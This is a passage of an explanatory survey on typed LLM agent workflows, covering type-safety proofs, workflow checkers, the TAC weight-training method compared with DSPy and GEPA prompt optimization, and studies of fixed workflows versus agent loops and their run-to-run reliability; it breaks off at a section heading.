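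Liu proves type safety in the usual two parts, progress and preservation. Progress means a well-typed program that has not finished can always take another step, unless a guard has failed. Preservation means no step changes the program's type. So if a well-typed agent stops, it returns a value of its declared type or reports a failed guard. Liu checked the core proofs with Coq, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

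The results about loops rest on two rules:

fix_n e v → e (λx. fix_{n−1} e x) v

fix_0 e v → v

Here e is the loop's body and v is its input. The body receives a copy of the loop with one fewer step, which it can call to continue. When no steps are left, the loop returns its input. Liu concludes that the body runs at most n times and that the total cost is at most n times the cost of the most expensive call. An agent with a limit of 20 steps and a model that costs $0.01 per call would cost at most $0.20.

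Liu's introductory overview describes a loop with zero steps as stuck, meaning that the program has no next step. This contradicts the second rule, the termination proof and the linter's documentation, in which the loop returns its input. The overview must be wrong, because the progress theorem allows a program to get stuck only at a failed guard.

Under this rule, a real agent's loop returns its current text whether it has finished or run out of steps, because Liu models the tool for stopping as a function that returns its input unchanged. If an agent working on the problem about Tom's car washes reaches its step limit with only the monthly figure, 60, the next step receives a well-typed string and no warning that the work is unfinished.

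### What the proofs assume

In λ_A, the basic type is plain text, and every model call is a function from text to text. Type safety therefore guarantees that the model returns a string, which it would do even without type checking. Stricter requirements, such as valid JSON, have to go into guards, and the type safety theorem allows guards to fail.

Liu also assumes that every call returns. Real services time out or refuse requests, so an engine needs a time limit for each call and a rule for handling failures. Liu further assumes that a model at temperature zero is deterministic, which Rabanser and colleagues' work contradicts. Type safety and the limit on steps don't depend on this assumption, because any string is a valid output and the step counter decreases whatever the model returns. But Liu's definition of equivalence does, because it requires two pipelines to return the same output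 for every input, and a pipeline whose output varies would not be equivalent to itself. Liu notes that 72% of the configurations that state a temperature set it at 0.3 or lower, but outputs can still vary at 0.3 because the model is still sampling.

The cost bound needs the most care. Its proof counts only one paid call per step, but each step of a ReAct loop contains a model call and usually a tool call. Liu's test of the bound counts both, which makes the limit for 20 steps $0.40 if each call costs a cent. The price of a model call also rises as the prompt grows. If the first call costs one cent and each later call costs a cent more than the one before, 20 calls cost $2.10. The formula still holds if it uses the price of the most expensive call, 20 cents, which gives a limit of $4.00. But the designer has to cap the length of the prompt to know that price in advance.

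The written proof also assumes that the body continues the loop at most once per step, but the types don't enforce this. A body could send its result through the rest of the loop twice at each step. With a limit of 20, it would then run 2^20 − 1 times, which would cost about $10,500 at a cent per run. The program would still end, and the bound on steps is sound for ordinary agent loops because they continue only once per step.

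### An audit of 835 configurations

Liu built a linter from these rules and ran it on 835 agent configurations (settings files that list an agent's model, prompt, tools and limits) from GitHub. The linter found at least one error in 786 files (94.1%). The most common error was the lack of a tool for stopping (483 files), followed by an empty system prompt (282) and no named model (51).

The 94.1% figure doesn't estimate how many agents are broken, because the linter read only the settings file and many developers put the prompt or the tools in Python code. Over half of the files belonged to one framework, CrewAI, which defines its tools in code by design. Liu checked 50 errors from the other frameworks by hand, looking through the repositories, and found that only 27 were real, a precision of 54%.

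When the linter also checked the Python code, precision rose to 96% on those 50 errors and to 100% on a sample of 175. For the CrewAI files in the larger sample, Liu inferred the right verdict from how the framework works instead of inspecting each file. After Liu also changed the linter to detect the frameworks' other ways of stopping, 88 configurations, about 11%, still had no visible way to stop. The audit is stronger evidence that agents' definitions are scattered across files than that most agents are faulty.

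### Conditions before and after each step

Types describe one piece of data at a time. *Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) checks whether the steps of a workflow fit together, using Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs. Each step has preconditions, which must hold before it runs, and postconditions, which should hold afterwards. For the second call in the maths workflow, the precondition might be that a rationale exists and the postcondition that a valid Expression exists. Lean then checks that earlier steps establish each step's preconditions.

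The check relies on an assumption that Wang and colleagues call LLMExec: if a step's preconditions hold, the model can produce a result that satisfies the step's postconditions. Formally, this means only that such a result exists, not that the model will produce it. A workflow that passes the check is consistent if every model step satisfies its postconditions. A workflow that fails may still give right answers, because a model can sometimes complete a step without the missing information.

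In one workflow for repairing software, the instructions referred to earlier findings, but each step ran without the conversation history. After Wang and colleagues gave the steps that history, GPT-5.2's success rate on 50 hard problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults, rose from 52% to 62%, and GLM-5's rose from 48% to 60%. They also compared three workflows that passed the check with three that failed it. On the same problems, five models averaged 58.3% with the passing workflows and 43.5% with the failing ones. Three workflows per group is a small sample, so the improvement from adding the history is more convincing. Even with the passing workflows, the models failed to solve about 42% of the problems on average.

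After a run, another layer checks the trace to see whether the postconditions held. In the 12 workflows of the main experiments, code could check 1,302 of the 1,460 conditions, and the other 158 needed a model's judgement. A model also wrote the conditions. Wang and colleagues found mistakes in 36 of them, but correcting these changed no verdict.

### What an analyser can read off a fixed graph

An analyser can find some design faults in a workflow's graph before anyone runs it. These include a loop with no exit, a route to a step that doesn't exist, a required input that no step supplies, and two parallel steps that overwrite the same variable. It can also find a coordinating step that has tools it should not have, or a request for human approval in the wrong place.

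Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows*, built such an analyser and tested it on 135 faulty workflows from public bug reports, each paired with its repaired version. The frameworks' own checks had accepted all 135. The analyser flagged 84% of the faulty workflows, and 91% of its warnings were correct. Language models acting as reviewers caught between 77% and 88% of the faults, but also flagged about half or more of the repaired versions.

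The analyser found half of the faults with structural checks alone, which use only the arrows of the graph. Finding the others required information about how each step behaves, such as which inputs are mandatory and what happens when two steps write to one variable. Chen and colleagues included only faults that leave a trace in the graph, so the 84% figure does not apply to all workflow failures. An agent loop has a sparse graph, which gives an analyser much less to check.

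### A wrong answer that passes every check

*The Constraint Tax* (2026) calls the most worrying outcome of rigid formats "wrong answer, valid schema", and *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) describes how outputs with the correct structure can still have the wrong meaning. The maths workflow can show how far such an answer gets through the workflow's steps.

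In the earlier question about Joseph's total spending, he spent $500 in May and $60 less in June, for a total of $940. The first call might write a rationale that works out June's spending but omits adding May's, and the second call might then accurately translate that rationale into 500 − 60.

The parser accepts the expression, which has a permitted operator with a whole number on each side. Constrained decoding would have allowed every token. The result, 440, passes a test for non-negative whole numbers. The workflow has no loop, so it ends after two model calls and one evaluation, within any sensible budget. Each step has the input its preconditions require, and the graph has no missing routes or unused steps. The workflow returns 440, which is what Joseph spent in June.

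A programmer might add a predicate requiring the expression to contain every number in the question. The wrong expression passes, because it contains both 500 and 60. The expression that Lin and colleagues' system produced, 500 + 440, gives the right total but fails, because it doesn't contain 60.

The important condition is that the expression answers the question. The designer can write this as a postcondition, but ordinary code has no general way to test it without solving the problem. A second model could judge it but might also overlook the word "total".

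## How can a typed workflow be trained on data?

A workflow can pass every check and still return a wrong answer, so its designer also needs a way to make right answers more likely. Once the steps and types are fixed, the designer can adjust only the prompts and the model's weights. DSPy's best-known optimizers adjust the prompts, while Type-Compliant Adaptation Cascades (TACs), a method from Lin and colleagues at Google, adjusts the weights. It trains all the model steps in a hand-designed workflow together, using examples that contain only questions and final answers.

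### Adaptors and fixed code

A TAC is a graph whose nodes hold typed data. Each step takes data from one or more nodes and fills in another. The graph has no cycles, so a designer who wants a loop has to write it out as a fixed number of repeated steps.

A step is either fixed code, such as the evaluator in the maths workflow, or a language model with an adaptor, which is a small set of extra weights. Lin and colleagues use the smallest version of LoRA, a common technique. It adds the product of a column of numbers, a, and a row of numbers, b^T, to a weight matrix W, so the step computes with W + ab^T. Training changes only a and b. For Gemma 2 27B, an open-weight model from Google, each adaptor has 1.4 million numbers, or about one for every 19,000 weights. Each model step has its own adaptor, so one can specialise in reasoning and another in writing expressions.

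### The probability of a trace

Given an input x, a model with adaptor weights θ assigns every possible string y a probability p(y | x; θ). A TAC sets this to zero if the string is invalid:

p̃(y | x; θ) = p(y | x; θ) · 1[y is valid]

The last factor is 1 if y parses as the declared type and 0 if it doesn't. "Tom pays $720 a year" therefore has probability zero as an Expression, however likely the model is to write it. Fixed code gives probability 1 to the output it computes and 0 to everything else. Unlike constrained decoding, a TAC doesn't scale up the probabilities that remain.

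The probability of a whole trace is the product of its steps' probabilities. In logarithms, the product becomes a sum:

log p̃(trace) = Σ_k log p̃(output of step k | input of step k)

In the example of Tom's car washes, suppose the model writes a certain rationale with probability 0.2. Given the question and that rationale, it writes (15 × 4) × 12 with probability 0.5. The evaluator then returns 720 with probability 1, so the trace has probability 0.2 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.1. (Real texts have far smaller probabilities.) A trace with an invalid expression has probability zero, and so does one in which the evaluator returns 700 for (15 × 4) × 12.

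Summing p̃ over all possible traces gives Z, the probability that every step produces valid data. Z measures type compliance for the whole workflow. If 90% of rationales are valid, and 80% of expressions are valid whatever the rationale, then Z = 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

### Filling in the missing steps

The training data would contain the question about Joseph's spending and its answer, 940, but no rationale or expression. Lin and colleagues' algorithm, TACSTaR, has the workflow generate the rationale and expression itself. It extends STaR, an earlier method that trains a model on its own successful reasoning.

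In each epoch (one pass through the training data), TACSTaR runs the workflow on every question and keeps the trace of each run that reaches the right answer. Suppose the workflow writes 500 − 60 for Joseph and returns 440 instead of 940. The algorithm discards this trace and tries again with the adaptors switched off, giving the first model call both the question and the answer. The model now has to explain how to get to 940, which is easier than finding it. The second call still receives only the question and the new rationale. If it writes 500 + 440, the evaluator returns 940 and the algorithm keeps the trace. If this attempt also fails, the algorithm skips the question until the next epoch.

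TACSTaR then updates the adaptors to make the kept traces more likely. It treats each rationale as if the model had written it from the question alone, so the adaptor learns to produce rationales without seeing the answer. Because the log-probability of a trace has a separate term for each step, the algorithm can compute the adaptors' updates in parallel. The updated workflow produces the traces for the next epoch.

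The algorithm checks only the types and the final answer. A rationale that just states a total of 940, followed by the expression 940 + 0, would pass, and the adaptors would then learn from it even though it doesn't show how to reach that total.

A variant called Amortized TACSTaR also trains a helper workflow, which sees both the question and the answer and proposes the intermediate steps. The algorithm uses the helper when both ordinary attempts fail. With Gemma 2 27B, this raised accuracy from 36.0% to 41.7% on FinQA, a set of numerical questions about companies' financial reports. On MGSM, a set of grade-school maths problems in several languages, it made almost no difference (82.2% to 82.4%).

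### Dropping the normalizing term

The probabilities of all traces add up to Z rather than 1, so the properly normalized probability of a trace is p = p̃/Z. Standard training would increase log p, following the gradient (the direction of steepest increase):

∇ log p = ∇ log p̃ − ∇ log Z

The last term depends on every string the model could generate, so estimating it takes a lot of compute and gives noisy results. TACSTaR drops it and increases log p̃ instead. Since log p̃ = log p + log Z, this rewards the workflow both for fitting the data and for producing outputs with valid types.

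Lin and colleagues prove two results about this shortcut. The first is that it doesn't change which adaptors are best, provided the best ones comply perfectly with the types. Z is at most 1, so p̃ is at most p, and the two are equal when Z = 1. At the best adaptors, p̃ therefore equals the highest value p can reach, so no other adaptors can give a higher p̃.

The other result limits the error during training. No component of the dropped term is larger in absolute value than 2G(1 − Z), where G is the largest absolute value that any component of the gradient of a trace's log-probability can have. This holds because ∇ log Z is the average of these gradients over valid traces, and their average over all traces is zero, so ∇ log Z equals the difference between the two averages. Leaving out the invalid traces removes a share 1 − Z of the total weight, and rescaling adds the same amount to the valid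 ones. The weights therefore change by 2(1 − Z) in total, and each unit of change can shift each component of the average by at most G.

The limit is 2G × 0.005 = 0.01G at Z = 0.995, 0.2G at Z = 0.9, and G at Z = 0.5. The last limit doesn't help, because an average of gradients can't exceed G anyway. The shortcut is therefore safe only once the model mostly complies.

When Lin and colleagues trained Gemma 7B on MGSM, the model quickly learned to produce outputs that parse. The share that failed to parse fell from 83.0% in the first epoch to 1.0% in the second and 0.4% in the fourth. TACSTaR collects an epoch's traces before it updates the adaptors, so the 83.0% is probably the untrained model's failure rate. By the ninth epoch, Z averaged about 99.5%, estimated from 100 sampled traces per validation question. That average excludes some languages because their training had already stopped.

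The guarantees are limited. A language model normally gives every token some probability, so Z can approach 1 but not reach it. Lin and colleagues accept that their justification may fail on harder problems or with smaller adaptors. The theorems also cover only the dropped term, not the bias that TACSTaR can introduce by training on whichever successful traces it finds, including some that the model wrote after seeing the answer.

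### Results against prompt optimization

Lin and colleagues trained on 100 examples per task (per language for MGSM) and validated on 30 more. Their baselines were DSPy programs that used constrained decoding and the same input and output types. They tuned the programs' prompts with two optimizers. BootstrapFewShotWithRandomSearch looks for a good set of worked examples to put in the prompt. MIPROv2 searches for instructions and examples together, using the scores so far to choose what to try next.

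The table compares the best DSPy result with the TAC result. MuSR consists of reasoning puzzles such as murder mysteries. MGSM-SymPy uses MGSM's questions but requires an arithmetic expression as the output.

| Task | Model | Best DSPy result | TAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinQA | Gemma 7B | 0.7% | 9.7% |
| FinQA | Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 24.7% |
| FinQA | Gemma 2 27B | 12.7% | 34.0% |
| MuSR | Gemma 7B | 36.5% | 62.6% |
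| MuSR | Qwen 3 8B | 61.5% | 63.7% |
| MuSR | Gemma 2 27B | 51.5% | 65.0% |
| MGSM | Gemma 7B | 1.6% | 27.3% |
| MGSM | Gemma 2 27B | 81.9% | 82.2% |
| MGSM-SymPy | Gemma 2 27B | 57.1% | 75.9% |

TACs lead in every row, but two of the differences are too small to mean much. The 2.2-point lead on MuSR with Qwen 3 8B is about 8 questions out of 366, and the 0.3-point lead on MGSM is about 3 out of 1,080.

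### How much of the lead comes from training?

The two sides differ in more than how they were tuned. For each test question, a TAC draws 32 traces and returns the answer with the highest total probability, while the DSPy programs in the main comparison answer once. The prompts also differ. Lin and colleagues' results for untrained workflows, with the same structure and prompts as the trained ones, help to separate these effects. All of the following results are for Gemma 2 27B:

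| Task | Best DSPy result | Untrained workflow | Trained workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM-SymPy | 57.1% | 69.5% | 75.9% |
| FinQA | 12.7% | 13.0% | 36.0% |
| MGSM | 81.9% | 45.4% | 82.2% |

On MGSM-SymPy, the untrained workflow was already 12.4 points ahead of DSPy, and training added only 6.4, so about two thirds of the lead must come from something else, such as the prompts, the workflow's structure or the 32 traces. DSPy's two-step program scored 0% in all nine languages before and after optimization. That looks more like a formatting problem than a maths problem, since the one-step program got more than half of the same questions right.

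On FinQA, the improvement came from training. The trained TAC scored 36.0% in this comparison, slightly above the 34.0% in the main results. Lin and colleagues also tested whether DSPy only needed more computation. They increased MIPROv2's search from 12 trials to as many as 300 and took a majority vote over up to 500 answers per question. DSPy's best score was 14.3%, even though the largest votes used about nine times as many tokens at test time as the TAC. With its ordinary settings, DSPy used far fewer test tokens than the TAC, about 0.5 million against 29 million.

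The FinQA results call for caution for two reasons. First, the questions come with long passages and tables, which left no room for worked examples in the models' 8,192-token context window. Adding examples is one of MIPROv2's main methods, but here it could tune only the instructions. Second, scoring required an exact match with the reference answer, so some of the gain may come from learning how FinQA writes its answers, such as how it rounds numbers, rather than from better reasoning.

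MuSR puzzles have a short list of possible answers, so the TAC can estimate the probability of each and return the most likely one. Gemma 2 27B scored 65.0% this way, but only 51.6% when the same trained workflow wrote out its answers, nearly the same as DSPy's 51.5%. Gemma 7B did gain from training, since it scored 62.1% even when it wrote out its answers.

TACs can change the model's weights and these DSPy baselines can't, but two of Lin and colleagues' tests suggest that not all weight tuning works as well as a TAC, at least for Gemma 2 27B. Training the model to answer directly, with no rationale step, reached only 17.3% on FinQA and 24.7% on MGSM. The original STaR method, which trains on rationales but has no types, reached 76.9% on MGSM, below both the TAC and the best DSPy program. The workflow's structure evidently matters too, though more steps don't always help. On HotPotQA, whose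 questions combine facts from several articles, a workflow with a separate rationale step scored 32.0%, while direct training scored 34.0%.

### Tuning weights inside DSPy

DSPy can also tune a model's weights. An early method, BootstrapFinetune, runs a program on the training questions, collects each step's inputs and outputs, and trains the model on them. *Fine-Tuning and Prompt Optimization* (2024) tested it on three small models. Weight tuning alone scored lower than prompt optimization alone in all eight cases with results for both, and the paper proposed alternating between the two. It also notes that tuning weights first leaves little to train on if the untrained program rarely gets an answer right. TACSTaR addresses this problem by making a second attempt with the answer shown.

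Ziems, Soylu and colleagues (2025), in *Composing Policy Gradients and Prompt Optimization for Language Model Programs*, brought reinforcement learning to DSPy. They adapted GRPO, which runs the same input several times and compares the scores. A run with score r gets the value

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. Training makes the outputs of above-average runs more likely and those of below-average runs less likely. In a program with several steps, two calls can have different prompts even when the original question is the same. The adapted method, mmGRPO, therefore groups calls by step and position, such as the second search query in each run. Every call receives the final score of its run, so nobody has to grade the steps in between.

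Ziems and colleagues ran prompt optimization, weight tuning and their combination on the same programs, which is the comparison missing from the TACs study. They used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B on three tasks: sorting bank customers' messages, answering requests without leaking private data, and finding the articles needed to check a claim. The average scores were as follows:

| Method | Average score |
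|---|---|
| Prompts that ask for reasoning, no tuning | 66.3 |
| MIPROv2 (prompts only) | 70.0 |
| mmGRPO (weights only) | 71.2 |
| MIPROv2, then mmGRPO | 73.4 |

Tuning weights with mmGRPO scored only 1.2 points higher overall than tuning prompts with MIPROv2, and it did worse on the article-finding task with Llama, where it scored 60.2 against MIPROv2's 63.4. Weight tuning also took 18.7 hours on two H100 chips, compared with 1.4 hours on one for MIPROv2, or about 27 times as much chip time. Ziems and colleagues think better prompts help weight tuning because they produce more good runs for the reinforcement learning to build on.

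These gaps are much smaller than the 21 points by which the TAC beat DSPy on FinQA with Gemma 2 27B. The two studies don't contradict each other, since their tasks and models differ, but they show that the TAC results can't be assumed to hold for weight tuning in general. Further tuning and a later version of mmGRPO that groups whole runs instead of single calls raised Qwen's score on the article-finding task from 71.0 to 75.3, so these methods may still have room to improve.

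### Newer prompt optimizers

Prompt optimization has also improved. A GRPO score is a single number, which shows that a run failed but not why. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses the text of the run instead. It picks one step of a workflow, runs the workflow on a few training examples, and collects that step's inputs, outputs and reasoning, along with any written feedback from the scoring, such as a compiler's error message. A language model reads this material, diagnoses what went wrong and rewrites the step's prompt. If the new prompt does better on the same examples, GEPA adds it to a pool of candidates and tests it on a larger set.

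GEPA chooses which prompt to improve next based on the best results on each example, not just the average. Suppose one prompt solves the first two of three examples, while another solves only the third. The second has a lower average, but GEPA may still build on it because its instructions work on an example where the first prompt fails.

Agrawal and colleagues describe a workflow that searches twice before it answers. The original prompt for the second search only asked the model to produce a query from the question and a summary of the first results. GEPA expanded this prompt into a page of advice. For example, if the first search has found the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the next query should name the region.

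GEPA never changes the weights, but with Qwen 3 8B it beat GRPO by 6% on average across six tasks, using up to 35 times fewer runs than the 24,000 GRPO used. Its total gain over the starting prompts was 13%, compared with 5.6% for MIPROv2. GEPA also works with commercial models such as GPT-4.1 Mini, because it needs only the text they produce. TACs need a model whose weights the developer can train and whose token probabilities the software can read, which rules out many of the strongest models.

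Later studies are less favourable to GEPA. *Simplicity Goes Far* (2026) found that a simpler optimizer matched GEPA's average accuracy of about 61% with GPT-4.1 Mini, at lower cost. Both did better than MIPROv2, the optimizer that Lin and colleagues used, which reached 56.9%. But with Qwen 3 8B, a variant called GEPA-Merge did worse than no optimization. *p1* (2026) reports that GEPA barely improved on the base model when the training set mixed very different reasoning problems, and that its prompts tended to memorize training examples. GEPA may therefore work best on tasks whose questions are similar enough for the same advice to help with many of them.

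### The missing comparison

No one seems to have compared TACs directly with GEPA or with weight-tuned DSPy programs. Lin and colleagues cite the work on alternating prompt and weight tuning but did not use it or GEPA as a baseline. Ziems and colleagues mention GEPA only as something to combine with mmGRPO in future work. *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) compares prompt optimizers with weight tuning, but the tuning method is DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse outputs.

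The published scores for TACSTaR can't be compared directly with those for mmGRPO or GEPA. All three studies used Qwen 3 8B, but Lin and colleagues tested TACSTaR on FinQA and MuSR, which neither Ziems and colleagues (mmGRPO) nor Agrawal and colleagues (GEPA) used. A useful experiment would run all three methods on FinQA with the same workflow, the same 100 training examples and the same number of answers per test question.

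Testing a stronger model would also help. The largest model Lin and colleagues trained has 27 billion parameters and dates from 2024. On MGSM, the TAC's lead fell from 25.7 points with Gemma 7B to 0.3 with Gemma 2 27B, while on FinQA it grew from 9.0 to 21.3. From these models alone, it is hard to predict how much TACs would improve a current one.

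## Do fixed workflows do better than agents that choose their own steps?

Lin and colleagues compared their trained workflows only with other workflows and single model calls. *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (Kumar, Lei and colleagues, 2026) compared hand-built workflows with agent loops on 19 tasks. The workflows had an average accuracy of 0.64, against 0.56 for a ReAct loop with the same tools, and cost less than half as much. Workflows also did better in other 2026 tests on tasks with a known procedure, but most of those tests used small or older models. On longer and more open-ended tasks, many of the best results now come from agent loops.

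### One toolkit, two kinds of control

Kumar and colleagues build every system from interfaces. An interface looks like the first lines of a Python function, with a name, typed inputs, an output type and a short description of what the function should do. The designer binds it to an implementation, which can be ordinary code, a single model call or a ReAct loop. Because the types stay the same, the designer can swap implementations without changing the rest of the program.

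A pseudo-tool is an interface bound to a model call, which the rest of the program calls like any other tool. In a workflow for solving murder mysteries, for example, a pseudo-tool could check one suspect's alibi. The model would receive only the call's inputs, such as the suspect's name and the story, and none of the earlier reasoning about other suspects.

The top-level interface takes the question and returns the answer. If the designer binds it to a Python function that calls the tools in a set order, the system is a workflow. If the designer binds it to a ReAct loop with the same tools, the system is an agent. Kumar and colleagues tested both, along with a single model call without tools, all using DeepSeek-V3.1. The table gives some of the results:

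| Task | Workflow | Agent loop | Single call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial reports (FinQA) | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| Income tax rules | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Medical records | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| Tracking objects in a story | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Customer service (τ-bench retail) | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| Working out dates | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| Questions about a table of penguins | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.93 |
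| Average of all 19 tasks | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Cost per 100 examples | $0.70 | $1.66 | $0.44 |

The workflow scored higher than the loop on 12 of the 19 tasks and was cheaper on all of them. More than half of its total lead came from two tasks, FinQA and the tax rules. On the other 17, the workflow averaged 0.64 and the loop averaged 0.60.

The loop beat the workflow on dates, geometric shapes, the penguin table, sentences about sports, medical formulas, maths problems with tables, and τ-bench retail, a simulation in which customers ask a shop to change their orders. Its lead was only about two of 54 test tasks on τ-bench retail and one of 75 on sports. On shapes and penguins, a single call beat both the workflow and the loop, so splitting these questions into steps made the answers worse whether code or the model chose the order.

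### Hand-tuned workflows against a default prompt

Over about six weeks, Kumar and colleagues improved their workflows by trying different tools and prompts on validation data. The agent loop got the finished tools but only a default prompt, which the software generated from the interface's description, so it had to work out a procedure that people had already written into the workflows. The 0.08 difference therefore reflects that prior knowledge of the procedure as well as the effect of fixing the steps in advance.

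The single-call results suggest that the prompt matters a lot. Kumar and colleagues also wrote and tuned prompts by hand for the single calls, which raised their average from 0.47 to 0.56, the same as the loop's. This gain is about as large as the workflow's lead over the loop. Much of the gain came from prompts that suggested a procedure; without them, the average was 0.50. Two of the tasks, medical records and τ-bench retail, need real tools. On the other 17, tuned single calls averaged 0.62, close to the workflow's 0.63 and well above the loop's 0.55.

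Tuning might have helped the loop too. Many of its tool calls failed because the model made errors in syntax or meaning. Kumar and colleagues say that hand-tuning can reduce these errors but is slow and expensive. They also report that some badly planned experiments with the loop cost hundreds of dollars. The choice of pseudo-tools also mattered. With a set that software had derived from earlier runs, a loop averaged 0.54 on eight of the tasks, almost matching the hand-built workflow's 0.55, but at more than 20 times the cost.

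DeepSeek-V3.1 dates from 2025, and nobody seems to have repeated this comparison with a leading model from late 2026. Lwin and Kumar found almost no difference in average accuracy in their COBOL test, which used somewhat stronger models and kept the prompts the same. This suggests that much of the difference in the 19-task comparison came from the workflows' better instructions rather than coded control flow.

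### The same procedure as text and as code

*Natural-Language Workflows Are Not Software Yet* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent with a fixed workflow when both were given the same written procedure. The test covered 488 cases in 11 fields, such as customer service and shipping dangerous goods. In one condition, an agent read the procedure and followed it. In the other, a model first converted the procedure into a workflow, in which a Python script chose the next step and every step declared the data it would read and write. Agents still carried out the steps.

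One procedure determines which care programme a patient should join. A patient qualifies for complex care if they have a high risk score or have recently had acute treatment. An agent following the written procedure can misread this "or" as "and", or can rely on the doctor's referral message instead of the treatment record. The workflow checks the condition in a separate step, which receives the risk score and the treatment record but not the referral message.

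The workflow raised the average success rate from 62% to 85% with GLM-4.7-Flash, from 46% to 82% with GPT-OSS-120B, and from 60% to 85% with Qwen3-235B. GPT-OSS-120B's gain is probably inflated. It scored 0% on order fulfilment and 9% on patient intake when it followed the text, while the other two models scored at least 85% on both, so it may have had a problem with formatting or tool use. Clearer instructions also explain part of the improvement. When Xu and colleagues had a model rewrite the text without turning it into a workflow, Qwen3-235B's average rose to 76%.

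Fairly cheap models followed the procedures, but stronger models, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, converted them into workflows. The workflows therefore relied partly on the stronger models' ability to interpret the text, and the test doesn't show how well those models would have followed it themselves.

The text did much better on one procedure, warehouse inspection, where Qwen3-235B scored 80% with the text and 50% with the workflow. Xu and colleagues attribute the low scores in this field to its need for judgement. However, all three models scored exactly 50% with the workflow, although their scores with the text ranged from 52% to 80%, so the workflow itself probably limited their scores.

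### Succeeding every time

An average score can't distinguish an agent that always solves eight tasks out of ten from one that has an 80% chance on each task. The designers of τ-bench introduced a measure called pass^k for this purpose. It estimates the chance that k runs of the same task all succeed, averaged over tasks:

pass^k = (1/T) Σ_t C(c_t, k) / C(n, k)

Here T is the number of tasks, n is the number of runs per task, c_t is the number of successful runs on task t, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. If four of a task's five runs succeed, the task contributes 6/10 to pass^2, because six of the ten pairs of runs contain no failure.

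The similarly named pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. For the agent that always solves the same eight tasks, pass^5 and pass@5 are both 80%. For the agent with an 80% chance on every task, pass^5 is 33% and pass@5 is above 99.9%. Failing a task every time raises the consistency score C_out but not pass^k.

Xu and colleagues ran each of the 25 medical cases ten times. The workflow succeeded in about 88% of single runs, and in all ten runs for about 72% of cases. The agent following the text succeeded in about 51% of single runs, and in all ten for about 16% of cases. The workflow's lead grew from 37 points to 56 when success in all ten runs was required. If the agent had had a 51% chance on every case, it would almost never have succeeded ten times in a row, so it must have handled a few cases reliably and the rest erratically.

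This is the best evidence in these studies that a workflow can make correct results more repeatable, but it comes from one small set of cases. In Lwin and Kumar's COBOL test, code control raised the accuracy of the worst runs by at most one point. *FlowScout* (2026), which generates workflows for tool use, reports a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) 62% lower than ReAct's. Its workflows also scored much higher on average, and a higher mean lowers this measure even when the scores vary just as much.

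Measures of repeatability can also pick up differences that don't matter. Dhage (2026), in *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems*, ran two small models 100 times each on two simple four-step tasks. Forcing a fixed order, with one tool for each step, raised the share of identical traces in only one of the four combinations of task and model, and lowered it in two. The tools, order and outputs were already almost identical in successful runs without the fixed order. The traces differed in the wording of a plan the model wrote at the start, such as "load_document" in one run and "Load Document" in another.

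Dhage then required the plan to fit a schema and recorded it in a standard form. After this change, 98% to 100% of the traces matched. Much of the improvement came from how the program recorded the plan. The agents had already succeeded in at least 97% of runs.

### How consistent are current agent loops?

Recent agents still often fail at tasks they have solved before. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) tested coding agents five times on each of a set of expert-written engineering tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 fully solved 47 tasks at least once but only 9 all five times. GPT-6 Astra fully solved 36 at least once and 15 all five times. Opus 5.5 would therefore be the better choice for a user who can check several attempts and keep the best one, and GPT-6 Astra for a user who needs the first attempt to be right.

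Other tests also show that an agent can solve a task in one run and fail it in another. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), an agent solved 24 tasks at least once, but only 12 of them in all of its repeated runs. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3-Flash solved 31% of one group of analytical tasks in all three attempts, and 54% in at least one.

Consistency also depends on the model. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) ran each of three models through the same coordinating program three times. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the same outcome every time on 93% of tasks, compared with 78% to 79% for DeepSeek-3.2 and GPT-4o. But that 93% includes the 28% of tasks on which Sonnet failed every time.

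However, Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. Overall reliability improved only slightly across 24 months of model releases, and it improved more on the structured customer-service tasks than on the open-ended ones.

### What companies use

Workflows were the usual choice in companies in 2025. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams with systems in production or on trial, and 16 of them used predefined workflows. One system prepares requests for insurance approval. It always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary and then identifies risks, but the agent decides how to carry out each stage. Only one team let its agent explore freely, in a sandbox with strict automatic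 checks.

Pan and colleagues also surveyed people who build agents. Of 60 deployed systems, 68% ran for about ten steps or fewer before a person stepped in, and 47% ran for fewer than five. These figures indicate how much freedom the systems had, but not whether they were workflows, since an agent loop that stops for approval after eight steps would count among the 68%.

The survey doesn't show which design performs better. The teams chose workflows because they wanted control and human oversight, and Pan and colleagues say the teams knowingly gave up some capability to get them. Few could measure the loss, since 15 of the 20 had no set of test cases with known answers. Among the surveyed systems, only 39% of teams had compared their agent with existing software or human work, and that comparison wouldn't show whether a workflow does better than an agent that chooses its own steps.

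The sample also leaves out systems that never reached a trial. Companies may approve workflows more readily because people can inspect them, in which case workflows would dominate in production even if loops gave better answers. Pan and colleagues recruited many participants through their own professional networks, and most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas.

The data were collected between April and November 2025, when the teams' leading models included Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3. Companies may have given agents more freedom since then.

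### Coding agents overtook a fixed pipeline

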